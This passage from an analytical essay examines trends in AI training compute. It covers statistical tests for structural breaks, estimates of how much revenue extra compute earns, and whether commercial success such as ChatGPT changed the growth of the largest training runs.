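BIC = *n* × ln(*S* ÷ *n*) + *p* × ln *n*

*S* is the sum of squared errors and *p* is the number of coefficients. A lower score is better, and only differences between scores for the same data matter. An extra coefficient improves the score only if it reduces the errors enough to outweigh the penalty for adding it. A break date is an unusually flexible coefficient, since the analyst can move it to wherever it best fits the noise. Boldea and Hall report work showing that, under some assumptions, the penalty for a break date should be three times that for an ordinary coefficient.

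In James Hamilton's 1989 regime-switching model, a series moves back and forth between unobserved states with different growth rates. The probability of switching in each period is fixed. The analyst starts with a probability that growth is in the fast state and updates it according to how well each state explains the newest data. The result, such as a 70 per cent chance that growth is now in the fast state, is more useful to a forecaster than a yes or no. But the method works best when a series has switched many times, as economies do between booms and recessions. Training compute has had perhaps two or three candidate switches in seventy years, too few to estimate how often they happen.

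### Epoch AI's search for breaks

In a 2024 study, Epoch AI compared four descriptions of each series: a straight line, a kinked line, a kinked line with a jump, and a hyperbolic curve. For the two kinked lines, it chose the break date with the lowest BIC, requiring at least ten AI models on each side. The table gives the BIC scores, which are comparable only within a row, and the yearly growth multiple after the break.

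| Sample | BIC, straight line | BIC, kink | BIC, kink and jump | Later growth, kink | Later growth, kink and jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models, without two AlphaGo systems | 222.4 | 201.5 | 203.2 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Frontier models, all | 239.3 | 201.4 | 195.1 | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| Ten largest language models | 151.2 | 136.3 | 135.7 | 5.0 | 6.7 |
| Notable models | 1,351.9 | 1,358.1 | 1,361.3 | 5.6 | 4.6 |
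| Notable language models | 682.7 | 693.2 | 694.8 | 6.5 | 71 |

The clearest result is a slowdown at the frontier around 2018. With AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero left out, a line with a kink scores 21 points better than a straight line. Growth after the kink is 4.2 times a year, with a 90 per cent interval of 3.6 to 4.9. The best estimate of the kink's date is January 2018, but the interval runs from October 2016 to August 2019.

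Lohn (2023), in *Scaling AI*, had already found a similar slowdown among models that used at least a tenth as much compute as the previous record holder. The BIC difference was 32 points, and Lohn treats anything under 2 as insignificant and 5 to 10 as strong evidence. Lohn used Epoch AI's data, so the agreement shows that the result holds for a different choice of models but doesn't rule out errors in the compute estimates.

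The kink is also favored under a harsher penalty. In a sample of 100 models, the penalty for each coefficient is ln 100, or 4.6 points. Counting the break date as three coefficients instead of one would reduce the kink's advantage from 21 points to about 12. The same change would reduce the advantage for the slowdown among the largest language models to only about 6.

Epoch AI also resampled its data 1,000 times and found that the kink beat the straight line at the frontier in every resample. This shows that no handful of models is responsible for the result. Unlike Hansen's bootstrap, it doesn't show how often steady growth would produce such a kink, because Epoch AI drew its resamples from the real data. If that data contained a kink by chance, most resamples would contain it too.

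The kink has strong statistical support, but it barely improves predictions of models left out of the data. Epoch AI repeatedly fitted a straight line and a kinked line to nine tenths of the data and measured how well each predicted the rest. For frontier models, excluding the AlphaGo systems, the mean squared error was 0.53 for the straight line and 0.51 for the kinked one. The choice between them matters more for predicting future models, because the two lines diverge over time.

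Including the two AlphaGo systems lowers later growth to 3.3 times a year in the kinked fit. That result depends on forcing the two lines to meet. The two systems, both enormous models from 2017, raise the end of the first line, so the second line starts higher and climbs more slowly. When Epoch AI also allowed a jump between the lines, the fit improved by 6 points and later growth was 4.4 times a year. Epoch AI had a reason to leave the systems out, since most of their compute went into simulating games.

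For notable models as a whole, the straight line has the best score, although an ordinary chi-squared test favors a kink (p ≈ 0.01). The interval for the break date runs from late 2013 to late 2023, and the interval for later growth runs from 3.9 to more than 100,000 times a year. A real change of slope would have given much narrower intervals. Epoch AI said it couldn't rule out an acceleration.

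The bottom row of the table shows how easily noise can look like an effect of commercial success. Among notable language models, the best date for a kink with a jump is November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the fitted growth after it is 71 times a year. But this fit scores 12 points worse than a straight line, and the interval for that growth rate runs from 4 to nearly 10,000 times a year.

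Growth in the training compute of the ten largest language models slowed in mid-2020, about when OpenAI released GPT-3. A single straight line fitted to these models gives growth of ten times a year, while a line with a kink gives later growth of 5.0 times a year, with an interval of 3.1 to 7.3. Epoch AI interprets the slowdown as the end of language models' catch-up with the rest of AI. This is the most convincing explanation of any break in the study because the same data can test it. If catch-up was the cause, growth should have slowed when the two groups met, and it did. The later growth rate is less certain, because also allowing a jump raises it to 6.7 times a year and the two fits have almost the same score.

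Google DeepMind's models show why it is risky to rely on BIC alone. Epoch AI kept the straight line for them, although a kink with a jump has a BIC 34 points better. The kink with a jump predicts left-out models slightly worse, and whether growth seems to speed up or slow down depends on details of the fit.

### Why growth might have slowed in 2018

Epoch AI tentatively attributes the frontier slowdown to a compute overhang, meaning available computing power that developers have not yet used. In the early 2010s, experiments were small relative to the hardware available to researchers. Once developers saw that deep learning improved with scale, they could increase training compute very fast by moving to small but rapidly growing clusters of GPUs. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, which take longer to get. About 100 V100 chips running for a month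 at 30 per cent utilisation would supply that much compute, and a research group could plausibly run out of spare machines at that point.

OpenAI's 2018 analysis fits this account, since it found that most of the early growth came from using more chips at once. But Epoch AI said it was not confident in the explanation and lacked the information to tell what had caused the slowdown. The estimated size and date of the slowdown also depend on how outliers and jumps are treated, so it isn't clear exactly what needs explaining.

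Lohn attributed the slowdown to diminishing returns. Each tenfold increase in compute brings a smaller improvement, and companies seemed increasingly reluctant to pay for it. Lohn pointed out that the gaps between successive GPT models had grown from about 250 days to 500 and then 1,000.

The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If developers had used up an overhang, the fast growth of the 2010s was the exception, and growth should settle at the pace at which they can buy and install chips. If they were losing interest in scale, growth should keep slowing. Later events favor the overhang explanation. GPT-5 came about 880 days after GPT-4, not 2,000. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. That total covers much more than training, but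 it is hard to reconcile with companies losing interest in scale.

### How long a real change would take to show

Suppose developers release ten frontier models a year, evenly spaced, and each typically lands 0.3 OOM above or below the trend. Growth then rises for good from five to eight times a year, which is 0.20 OOM a year faster. An analyst who knows the old slope and the date of the change fits a line to the new models alone. After *Y* years, the standard error of the new slope, its typical error from noise, is

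0.3 × √12 ÷ (*Y* × √(10*Y*)) ≈ 0.33 ÷ (*Y* × √*Y*) OOM a year

The standard error falls quickly because each extra year adds models and also lengthens the line.

| Years since the change | New models | Standard error (OOM a year) | Gap between slopes, in standard errors | Chance of passing a 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.33 | 0.6 | 10% |
| 2 | 20 | 0.12 | 1.8 | 42% |
| 3 | 30 | 0.063 | 3.2 | 90% |

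Even a change large enough to quadruple compute relative to the old trend within three years would probably go undetected for the first two years.

Three years is also optimistic, because a real analyst doesn't know the date of the change and faces wider scatter. In Hansen's slides, searching over dates raises the 1 per cent threshold for a single coefficient from 2.6 standard errors to about 3.5, so a gap of 3.2 no longer passes. The mean squared error in Epoch AI's frontier fits is about 0.5, which corresponds to a typical miss of 0.7 orders of magnitude. With that much scatter, the gap after three years is only 1.4 standard errors, and reaching 3.2 takes more than five years.

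An analyst can get an answer sooner by assuming that the new line starts exactly where the old one ended. This halves the standard errors, so the gap reaches 3.5 standard errors after two years. But under this assumption, a jump looks like a change of slope. If compute had jumped by a factor of 1.6 and then kept growing by a factor of 5 a year, the estimated growth rate after two years would be a factor of 7.1 a year.

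The calculation also treats each model's deviation from the trend as independent of the others. If developers instead size each run as a multiple of the last, an unusually large run raises the compute of every later one. The series then drifts away from any fixed trend line, and Boldea and Hall note that this drift is easy to confuse with a genuine break. It also makes real changes harder to detect. If yearly growth varied randomly with a standard deviation of 0.3 OOM, it would take about nine years for an increase of 0.20 OOM a year in the growth rate to reach two standard errors.

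Even when the change is real, switching to the new slope too early can make a forecast worse. In the example with 0.3 OOM of scatter, the old slope is wrong by 0.20 OOM a year, but an estimate from one year of new models has a standard error of 0.33. The old slope therefore gives better forecasts until about 16 months after the change. Hansen cites research with a compatible conclusion, that the best forecasts after a break use all the data since the break and some from before it.

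Epoch AI sees some signs that growth in the total computing power of chips sold each quarter has slowed further since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant. Any slowdown may only be a lull between generations of chips. Nvidia had recently begun shipping its Rubin chips, but had not recorded any sales of them by the quarter that ended in July 2026.

### Evidence that the process has changed

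The trend line alone is weak evidence of a regime change, so the case for one has to rest mostly on other evidence. The best evidence is the growth of the inputs to training compute. Measured in orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, their growth rates add up to that of compute. In the interview with Filan, Sevilla put the growth of compute at four times a year, or 0.60 OOM, and the improvement in chips at a fixed precision at 35 per cent a year, or 0.13 OOM. Most of the remaining 0.47 OOM came from higher spending, with smaller contributions from longer training runs and lower-precision arithmetic.

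A rise from five to eight times a year therefore requires another 0.20 OOM of growth a year. If it came from chips alone, they would have to improve 2.2-fold a year instead of 1.35-fold. If it came from spending alone, the annual growth multiple for spending would have to be 1.6 times as large as before. Changes of that size would show up in chip specifications or company accounts. If the compute line gets steeper but none of its inputs is growing faster, the more likely cause is a change in the sample or in how outsiders estimate compute.

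Other series can help identify a lasting change of slope if they don't share the training series' errors. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3 times a year. It also estimates that OpenAI's total computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. Neither figure depends on guesses about models' parameter counts, but they are not fully independent of the training series. Epoch AI estimated Gemini Ultra's training compute partly from the number of chips it thought Google had, and Sevilla said the result could be off by a factor of five. When outsiders estimate training compute this way, a boom in chip purchases raises their estimates even if developers don't use the chips for larger runs.

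A new slope should also predict the training compute of models that weren't used to fit it. Epoch AI used data up to May 2024 to estimate growth of 4.2 times a year after the 2018 slowdown. That rate fits the record models since then fairly well, but not the wider group of leading language models, whose growth Epoch AI still estimates at fivefold a year.

A forecaster can't predict the next break from the date of the last one alone. Hansen asked in 1992 how a forecaster who lets past events shift a slope arbitrarily can rule out such events in the future. The solution is to model what caused the break. If growth slowed because developers had used up spare hardware, another burst requires new spare hardware, which a forecaster can look for.

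A proposed cause counts most as evidence of a lasting change when someone names it, and roughly when it will act, before the data arrive, because nobody can then have chosen the explanation to fit the chart. Lohn and Musser (2022) came close to this in *How Much Longer Can Computing Power Drive Artificial Intelligence Progress?* They argued that the pace OpenAI had reported could not last, because of cost, limited hardware and engineering difficulty, and that a slowdown might already have begun. But by Epoch AI's best fit, growth had slowed four years earlier, so they explained the slowdown rather than predicting it.

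## How much more is a model worth when more compute goes into training it?

In controlled experiments, professionals became roughly 6 to 16 per cent more productive when they used a model trained with ten times more compute. Leading developers' revenue has grown much faster than those results would suggest, almost as fast as training compute. Better training methods, better products and new customers probably explain much of the gap. Some of it may also come from models becoming reliable enough for jobs that customers would not have given them before.

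### From loss to revenue

A developer can predict fairly well how far pretraining loss will fall with more compute, but not how much customers will pay for the result. Loss is an average over every token in a long text, while a customer pays for a finished job, such as a working program. A small fall in loss may not affect that job, or it may remove the one mistake that ruined it. The price also depends on the alternatives, so even a large improvement may earn little if a rival sells a model that is nearly as good for a tenth of the price.

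Value elasticity is the percentage rise in a model's revenue for a one per cent rise in its training compute. For larger changes, with an elasticity of *v*:

revenue multiple = (compute multiple)ᵛ

If *v* is 1, training with ten times as much compute brings in ten times as much revenue. The same increase in compute doubles revenue if *v* is 0.3, and raises it by 26 per cent if *v* is 0.1. The definition assumes that everything else stays fixed, which is never true in real markets.

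Revenue growth across the industry gives a crude upper estimate of the elasticity of revenue with respect to training compute. Benjamin Todd estimated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew by a factor of 3.2 in 2024, 4.7 in 2025 and 8 (annualised) in early 2026. If fivefold yearly growth in training compute had caused all of this growth, the elasticity would have been 0.7, then 1.0, then 1.3. These figures are almost certainly too high, because they include the effects of everything else that changed in those years.

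### Two experiments with professionals

An experiment can at least hold the users and their tasks fixed. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), Merali, an economist at Yale University, asked 300 professional translators to translate short English texts into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic, and randomly gave each of them one of 13 language models, or none. They translated one text without help, to measure their skill, and then five more that took about ten minutes each. Three experienced translators graded the work on a seven-point scale, and a grade of six or more earned a bonus.

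Merali (2025) extended the method to more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers in a second paper with the same main title, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*. Their tasks took about 26 minutes on average and included interpreting statistical tests and evaluating vendors' contracts. Pay for a task doubled if the grade was five or higher.

| Effect of ten times more training compute | Translators | Consultants, data analysts and managers |
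|---|---|---|
| Time per task | 12.3% less | about 6% less (not statistically significant) |
| Grade of the person's work | 0.25 points higher | no clear change |
| Earnings per minute, with bonuses | 16.1% higher | no clear change |
| Grade of the model's own work | not measured | 0.51 points higher |

Ten times more compute raised the translator's output by 16.1 per cent, an elasticity of only 0.065. But a customer would pay for the improvement over working without a model. Access to a model cut the average time per text from 601 seconds to 414, a saving of 187 seconds. Ten times more compute saved about another 51 seconds, which increased the saving by 27 per cent, an elasticity of about 0.1. If prices followed the time saved, a model trained with ten times the compute would sell for about a quarter more.

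Smaller models gave translators much of the benefit. Merali estimated that a model trained with about 10²³ FLOP gave them 55 per cent of the gain they got from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the largest model in the experiment, and that one trained with 10²⁴ FLOP gave them 73 per cent. Extra compute cut working time by 21.1 per cent for translators who were slow without AI, compared with 4.9 per cent for fast ones. Merali expected larger models to make more of a difference in other jobs, since translation is unusually easy for small ones.

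The second experiment did not confirm this, but its estimate is too imprecise to rule it out. The standard error in Merali's regression implies a 95 per cent interval from 16 per cent less time per task to 6 per cent more. Having a model mattered much more than which model it was. Average earnings per minute, before bonuses, were 50 per cent higher with AI than without it. Merali reports a gain of 81 per cent, but calculates it by dividing by the expected earnings on one reference task rather than the average for people without AI.

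Merali also tried to separate the effect of compute from that of better algorithms. Each year of model progress was associated with an 8.3 per cent reduction in time per task. Training compute in the sample grew about sixfold a year, which would account for 4.8 percentage points of that reduction at the estimated effect of compute. Merali attributed the remaining 3.5 points to algorithms, and gave the split as 56 per cent compute and 44 per cent algorithms.

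This split is very weak evidence. The interval around the compute effect is so wide that compute's share could be anything from none to all of the gain. The two estimates also come from different samples. The yearly trend includes people who worked without AI, whom Merali counted as if they had a model from November 2022, so part of the trend may reflect having a model at all. The compute estimate leaves these people out, but it doesn't control for the models' release dates. Newer models tend to be trained with more compute and better methods, so some of the effect attributed to compute may come from the methods.

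### When the model works alone

In the second experiment, Merali had the models do the analytical tasks by themselves, and their grades rose steadily with compute. The best averaged more than 6 out of 7, compared with 3.5 for people without AI. But people who used a model scored about 4.35 whichever one they had, because they improved the weak models' drafts and made the strong models' drafts worse.

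A customer who hands over a whole job might therefore gain much more from extra compute than one who uses a model as an assistant. The experiment can't show how much more, because the models worked alone only on self-contained analytical tasks. For tasks that required outside tools, such as building a project chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it, Merali tested only people working with a chatbot. AI raised their total earnings by $0.34 a minute, a gain too small to distinguish from zero, compared with $1.58 on analytical tasks. But the chatbot could not operate the tools itself, so this result is weak evidence about agents, which are models that carry out many steps on their own, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor.

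The tasks were also short, at 20 to 60 minutes. According to Todd, in spring 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a person 14 hours.

### What customers pay for a stronger model

Market prices cover more kinds of work than the experiments did. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied prices and usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. They measured capability with Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines eight benchmarks. Each extra point went with a 3.9 per cent higher price, so a model that scored ten points higher cost about 48 per cent more.

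If ten times more compute raised a model's score by ten points, the elasticity of price with respect to compute would be about 0.17. This is only an illustration, because the gain in points also depends on the training method. Revenue also depends on the number of tokens sold, which may be higher for a better model.

Capability alone explained a tenth of the variation in prices. A more important factor was whether a model was open-weight, meaning that anyone could download its parameters and run it. Open-weight models cost 87 per cent less than closed ones with the same score. Anyone with enough chips can sell access to them, so competition keeps their prices low.

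Most customers did not buy the strongest model. In December 2025, 90% of the tokens on OpenRouter went to models scoring about 60 or less, while the best scored more than 70. Demand for capability was highest in programming and lowest in translation, which fits Merali's finding that small models already did much of what translators needed. OpenRouter's customers are mostly startups and app developers, so their mix of jobs differs from that of the wider economy.

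A high price doesn't necessarily mean a high profit, either. Todd noted that Anthropic's Mythos cost about five times more than its predecessor, and took this as a sign that the model was about five times larger. A model with five times as many parameters takes about five times as much computation per token to run. Some customers valued the extra capability enough to pay the premium, but much of that premium may have gone on chips.

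### How long the premium lasts

A leading model doesn't stay ahead for long. The ten most-used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 accounted for about 60 per cent of usage, and none of them had existed in February. In *Demand for LLMs*, an earlier analysis of the same marketplace, Fradkin (2025) found that new models gained users quickly and that their usage levelled off within weeks.

Much of a new model's revenue also replaces revenue from its predecessor. Demirer and colleagues found that new versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet mainly took usage from older versions. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* describes this as the usual pattern, with few users coming from rival developers. Training a new model therefore adds less to a developer's revenue than the model brings in, although the developer might otherwise have lost the existing customers who switched to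 it.

The price of any fixed level of capability falls quickly. On OpenRouter, the lowest price of a model as capable as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives a slower rate for the cost of getting a given result, very roughly five to ten times a year, which accounts for changes in how many tokens a model needs. For example, reaching about 27 per cent on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and 5 million in December, but the newer model's price per token was higher, so the cost fell only about threefold.

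At those rates, the market price of a capability halves in about four to five months. If a model's price fell this fast and its sales volume stayed the same, its lifetime revenue would equal only five to eight months of revenue at the launch rate. But developers of closed models rarely cut prices. Their older models instead lose customers to newer ones, often from the same developer. The average price per token on OpenRouter stayed fairly stable during 2025, as customers moved to better models at similar prices. Price cuts also do little for revenue in the short run, since Demirer and colleagues estimated that a 10 per cent cut increases usage by only slightly more than 10 per cent.

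Open-weight models limit how long a developer can charge a premium. According to Epoch AI, the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026 on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The lag is longer on some other measures. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can't tune their models to tests they haven't seen, so the private figure is probably closer to the gap customers notice.

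Even so, many customers keep paying for closed models. Open-weight models' share of usage on OpenRouter rose to 45 per cent in August 2025 but fell back to 25 per cent by December. The researchers Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue estimate, according to MIT Sloan, that customers would save about $25 billion a year, in a market of more than $35 billion, by switching to open models wherever these were the better deal. On these figures, most of what customers spend is a premium they could in principle avoid, though the estimate leaves out the cost of switching, which can be large. Some may be starting to switch, since The Star's *Corporate America is getting hooked on open-source AI* (2026) reported in September that American companies were turning to open models as these caught up.

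### Ord's argument about diminishing returns

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that returns to scale are much poorer than AI companies' smooth curves suggest. In *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025), he points out that in OpenAI's original scaling law, halving the loss from 6 to 3 took about a million times more compute. The exponent was 0.05, so the compute needed rises with the twentieth power of the improvement, and 2²⁰ is about a million. Better algorithms reduced the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year, but Ord argues that this only lowers the starting amount of compute, and that the next step still takes the same multiple.

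The arithmetic is right, but how bad the result looks depends on the unit. Loss is a logarithm, so when it falls from 6 to 3, perplexity falls from about 400 to 20. The same improvement is twofold in one unit and twentyfold in the other, and the choice of unit doesn't affect what customers will pay.

Ord accepts this, and says that financial returns may grow much faster than technical measures of quality, and possibly faster than compute. That would explain why a few companies each invest as much as they can.

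Ord later argued that reinforcement learning raises running costs, because it improves models largely by teaching them to make good use of longer outputs, which the developer or customer pays for every time the model runs. Ord also estimated from OpenAI's charts that it took 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times more computation at the time of use. Epoch AI replied that the charts had few points and no numbers on the compute axis, and that the cost of a given capability falls too fast for high running costs to last. That fall in costs benefits customers but shortens the time in which a model can earn money.

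### Usefulness thresholds

The main reply to Ord is that a small improvement can open a whole market. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, suggested in an earlier analysis of scaling that small gains might "unlock" valuable capabilities. Greater reliability is the clearest way this could happen. If an agent gets each step of a 50-step job right 98 per cent of the time, it finishes without a mistake 36 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, that rises to 61 per cent, and at 99.8 per cent, to 90 per cent.

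Stakenborg (2026), in *Agent Economics*, turned this into a rough model of when agents pay. The model builds on a suggestion of Ord's that an agent has a half-life, *h*, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. In the simplest version, an agent working on a task of length *t* needs 2 to the power *t* ÷ *h* attempts, on average, for each success. If an hour's work costs *c* for the agent and *w* for a person, the agent is cheaper when

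*t* < *h* × log₂(*w* ÷ *c*)

Todd estimated that an agent could do an hour-long coding task for $0.30, compared with $30 for a person. At that ratio of 100, the agent is cheaper on tasks of up to 6.6 half-lives, where a half-life is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Reliability affects this limit far more than price does, because doubling the half-life doubles the length of task the agent can profitably take on, while halving its cost only raises the limit to 7.6 half-lives.

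This simple version is too favourable to agents, since at 6.6 half-lives only one attempt in a hundred succeeds, and someone has to identify which one. It also assumes a constant risk of failure, which implies that an agent that completes half of 14-hour tasks should complete 80 per cent of 4.5-hour tasks. Todd reports that Opus 4.6 reached 80 per cent only on one-hour tasks. Customers who need dependable work therefore have even more reason to wait for better reliability. Stakenborg revised the model after Ord commented on it.

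Coding agents are the best real example. Simon Willison, a programmer and widely read blogger, said the models released in November 2025 had improved incrementally "in a way that tips across an invisible capability line". Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". The change was hard to predict from benchmark scores. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.2 per cent before the change, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 77.9 per cent in November.

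These are enthusiasts' impressions, but spending moved in the same direction. By Todd's figures, Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first three months of 2026, an annualised growth rate of 81 times. The cost of renting an H100 chip, which had been falling by about 30 per cent a year, rose by 30 per cent in four months.

The value of the agents' work is harder to estimate. The writer Paul Ford, whom Willison quotes, cleaned up a data set with a $200-a-month subscription and said the job would once have cost a client $350,000. That may be a fair value if a client would have paid it. But many of the new projects are things nobody would have paid a person to do, such as an app that the theatre-software developer Chris Ashworth built for three users. For these, the cost of human labor greatly overstates the value.

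METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed a more careful measure in July 2026. An agent's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which it and people would achieve the same improvement. Agents are the better buy only below that budget. METR tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It estimated from interviews with two leading contributors that each further 1 per cent improvement costs about $2,500 in human labor.

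The results look like a threshold between older and newer models. The gains that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make disappeared when METR retested them, but the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. METR put the horizons of the models it tested at between zero and $3,000. At $2,500 for each 1 per cent of improvement, $3,000 corresponds to only about 1.2 per cent. A customer would save less than the horizon, because the agent's own costs have to be subtracted from it. The result also can't be converted into a market price, because METR measured agents working alone on one unusually well-defined problem.

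A participant in *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, from February 2026, asked for evidence on how a model's value changes with its capabilities. The participant noted that if a two-hour task is worth exactly twice as much as a one-hour task, value can't keep up with compute costs that more than double. Coding agents are evidence that value can rise much faster than this once a model becomes dependable, but they don't show that larger training runs were the cause. CSET had projected that a billion-dollar version of one model would pass about 80 per cent of a test and a trillion-dollar version 90 per cent, but users had already exceeded both figures by using existing models more inventively.

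Anthropic's own models are the strongest reason for doubt. Most of those it released in 2026, while its revenue was growing so fast, were trained with no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, less than a third of the current estimate for Grok 3, a model from early 2025. Compute may still have helped outside the final training run, through experiments or larger models whose outputs helped train smaller ones. But if only the final run counts, some of the fastest revenue growth in the industry came from models trained with far less compute than the largest ones.

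## Did commercial success change the growth of training compute?

Commercial success has not visibly changed how fast AI companies' largest training runs grow, though it has changed how much computing power the companies can buy and who pays for it. Sales of AI chips surged in the year after ChatGPT, and leading developers' revenue growth sped up again in 2026, but the compute used in the largest training runs grew no faster after either event. One reason is that a one-time jump in revenue should cause only a one-time jump in training compute.

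### Spending and compute per dollar

A run's training compute equals the money spent on it times the compute each dollar buys, so the yearly growth factors of the two multiply. According to Epoch AI, training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 a year and chip performance per dollar by 1.49. Multiplying these gives 5.2, close to the fivefold yearly growth in compute that Epoch AI reports for frontier language models. Spending adds 0.54 orders of magnitude a year and chip performance per dollar adds 0.17, so about three quarters of the growth comes from spending.

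The match is loose, partly because the fivefold trend starts in 2020 and the figure for chips starts in 2023. For the chip figure, Epoch AI divides the total performance of all AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them, in constant dollars. Performance per dollar also grew unevenly. It was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

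An earlier study, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), measured spending directly for 45 frontier models released between October 2015 and the end of 2023. It estimated what each developer's chips, servers and networking had cost, and assumed that this hardware lost about 28 per cent of its value each year. The cost of a training run was the value lost while the run used the chips, plus electricity. On this measure, costs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, with a 95 per cent interval of 2.0 to 3.1. Estimates based on rental prices were about twice as high but grew at nearly the same rate, by a factor of 2.6 a year.

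GPT-4 was the most expensive model in the study, at $40 million. Buying the hardware outright would have cost about $800 million, so a developer needs either far more capital than the cost of one run or a partner that has it. Cottier and colleagues projected that the largest run would cost over $1 billion by 2027.

A rough estimate for GPT-6 Astra suggests that ChatGPT did not cause the rise from 2.4 to 3.5 times a year. At 16-bit precision and 30 per cent utilisation, the model's estimated training compute would take about 880 million hours on H100 chips. Todd put the rent of an H100 at around $2 an hour in spring 2026, so the training would cost about $1.8 billion. Doubling GPT-4's $40 million cost to approximate a rental price gives $80 million. Spending therefore grew about 2.4 times a year between the two models, the same rate as in the earlier study. If the ratio of the two costs is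 wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the growth rate is between 2.0 and 3.0, still below 3.5.

### How much should a developer spend?

A simple model shows what commercial success ought to do. Suppose a model trained with compute *C* earns revenue of *k* × *C*ᵛ. Here *v* is the value elasticity, and *k* stands for everything else that affects revenue, such as the number of customers and the quality of the product. If a dollar buys *p* FLOP, the developer's profit is

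*k* × *C*ᵛ − *C* ÷ *p*

As long as *v* is below 1, profit is highest when the last dollar spent on training brings in exactly one dollar of revenue:

*v* × *k* × *C*ᵛ⁻¹ = 1 ÷ *p*

Rearranging this and taking logarithms gives the growth of the most profitable amount of compute, in orders of magnitude a year:

growth of *C* = (growth of *k* + growth of *p*) ÷ (1 − *v*)

Multiplying both sides of the earlier condition by *C* gives a second result:

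training spending = *v* × revenue

A developer with an elasticity of 0.1 should therefore spend a tenth of its revenue on training. If the elasticity stays fixed, training spending grows at the same rate as revenue.

The table shows how the elasticity changes the other results, with chips improving 1.49-fold a year.

| Value elasticity | Yearly growth of *k* needed for fivefold growth in compute | Effect on compute if *k* triples once |
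|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.9 times | 3.4 times higher |
| 0.3 | 2.1 times | 4.8 times higher |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 9 times higher |

A successful new product that triples *k* once therefore raises the level of training compute but doesn't permanently change its growth rate. The slope changes lastingly only if *k* keeps growing faster or the elasticity rises. If the elasticity rose from 0.1 to 0.3, perhaps because customers began giving whole jobs to AI models, compute growth would eventually rise from five times a year to about eight.

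OpenAI's figures fit poorly with the prediction that training costs stay a constant share of revenue. Its revenue in 2022 was $28 million, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), and GPT-4's final training run cost more than that on either measure. GPT-6 Astra's estimated cost of $1.8 billion is about 4 per cent of OpenAI's revenue, which was running at over $40 billion a year in August 2026.

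The model fails in 2022 because it assumes the developer pays for training out of current revenue, whereas OpenAI's investors were paying for revenue they expected later. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached $1 billion during 2023, and renting the compute to train GPT-4 cost about 8 per cent of that.

Competition can also push spending far above the level in the model. Suppose five equal developers divide a fixed market in proportion to their training compute. Each then maximises its profit by spending 80 per cent of its revenue on training, even though the extra compute does not enlarge the market. In such a race, training compute grows with market size and with chip performance per dollar.

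Supply limits work in the opposite direction. If developers' revenue rises faster than manufacturers can make chips, some of the extra money only raises the price of compute. If the elasticity is 1 or more, as the crudest industry-wide estimates suggest, there is no most profitable size, and the developer should spend whatever it can raise. Investors and chipmakers then set the limit.

### Corporate laboratories in 2015 and 2016

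The first jump in training compute that money might explain came well before AI models earned much. A group of very large models began with AlphaGo in late 2015, and Sevilla and colleagues attributed it to larger corporate budgets.

The new budgets raised the level of training compute but did not speed up its growth. Among models that set a record for training compute, the doubling time was 7.2 months from 2009 to 2016 and 7.5 months from 2016 to 2022, leaving out AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master. These fits show no sign of a lasting increase in the growth rate, but they use only seven and nine models, respectively, so they could miss a moderate change of slope.

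The costs of individual projects suggest the same. Sevilla and colleagues collected outside estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero in 2017, $12 million for AlphaStar in 2019 and $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020. These estimates are rough. Cottier and colleagues put AlphaGo Zero at only $600,000, possibly because they didn't count the simulated games that used most of its compute. If the higher figure is right, companies made a large one-time commitment and then spent less on their biggest projects for several years.

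Corporate money mattered to this jump in 2015 and 2016, but it came from the companies' other businesses, not from customers paying for the models. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaStar were not products, though the publicity they won DeepMind may have justified their cost to Google. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3, but earned at most tens of millions of dollars a year from it.

### ChatGPT and the chip surge of 2023

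ChatGPT, released in November 2022, had a much clearer effect on chip sales. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold AI chips equivalent to about 77,000 H100s in the last quarter of 2022 and 450,000 in the last quarter of 2023, nearly six times as many. At Epoch AI's assumed prices, spending on these chips rose 4.6-fold, so most of the growth came from higher spending and the rest from better chips.

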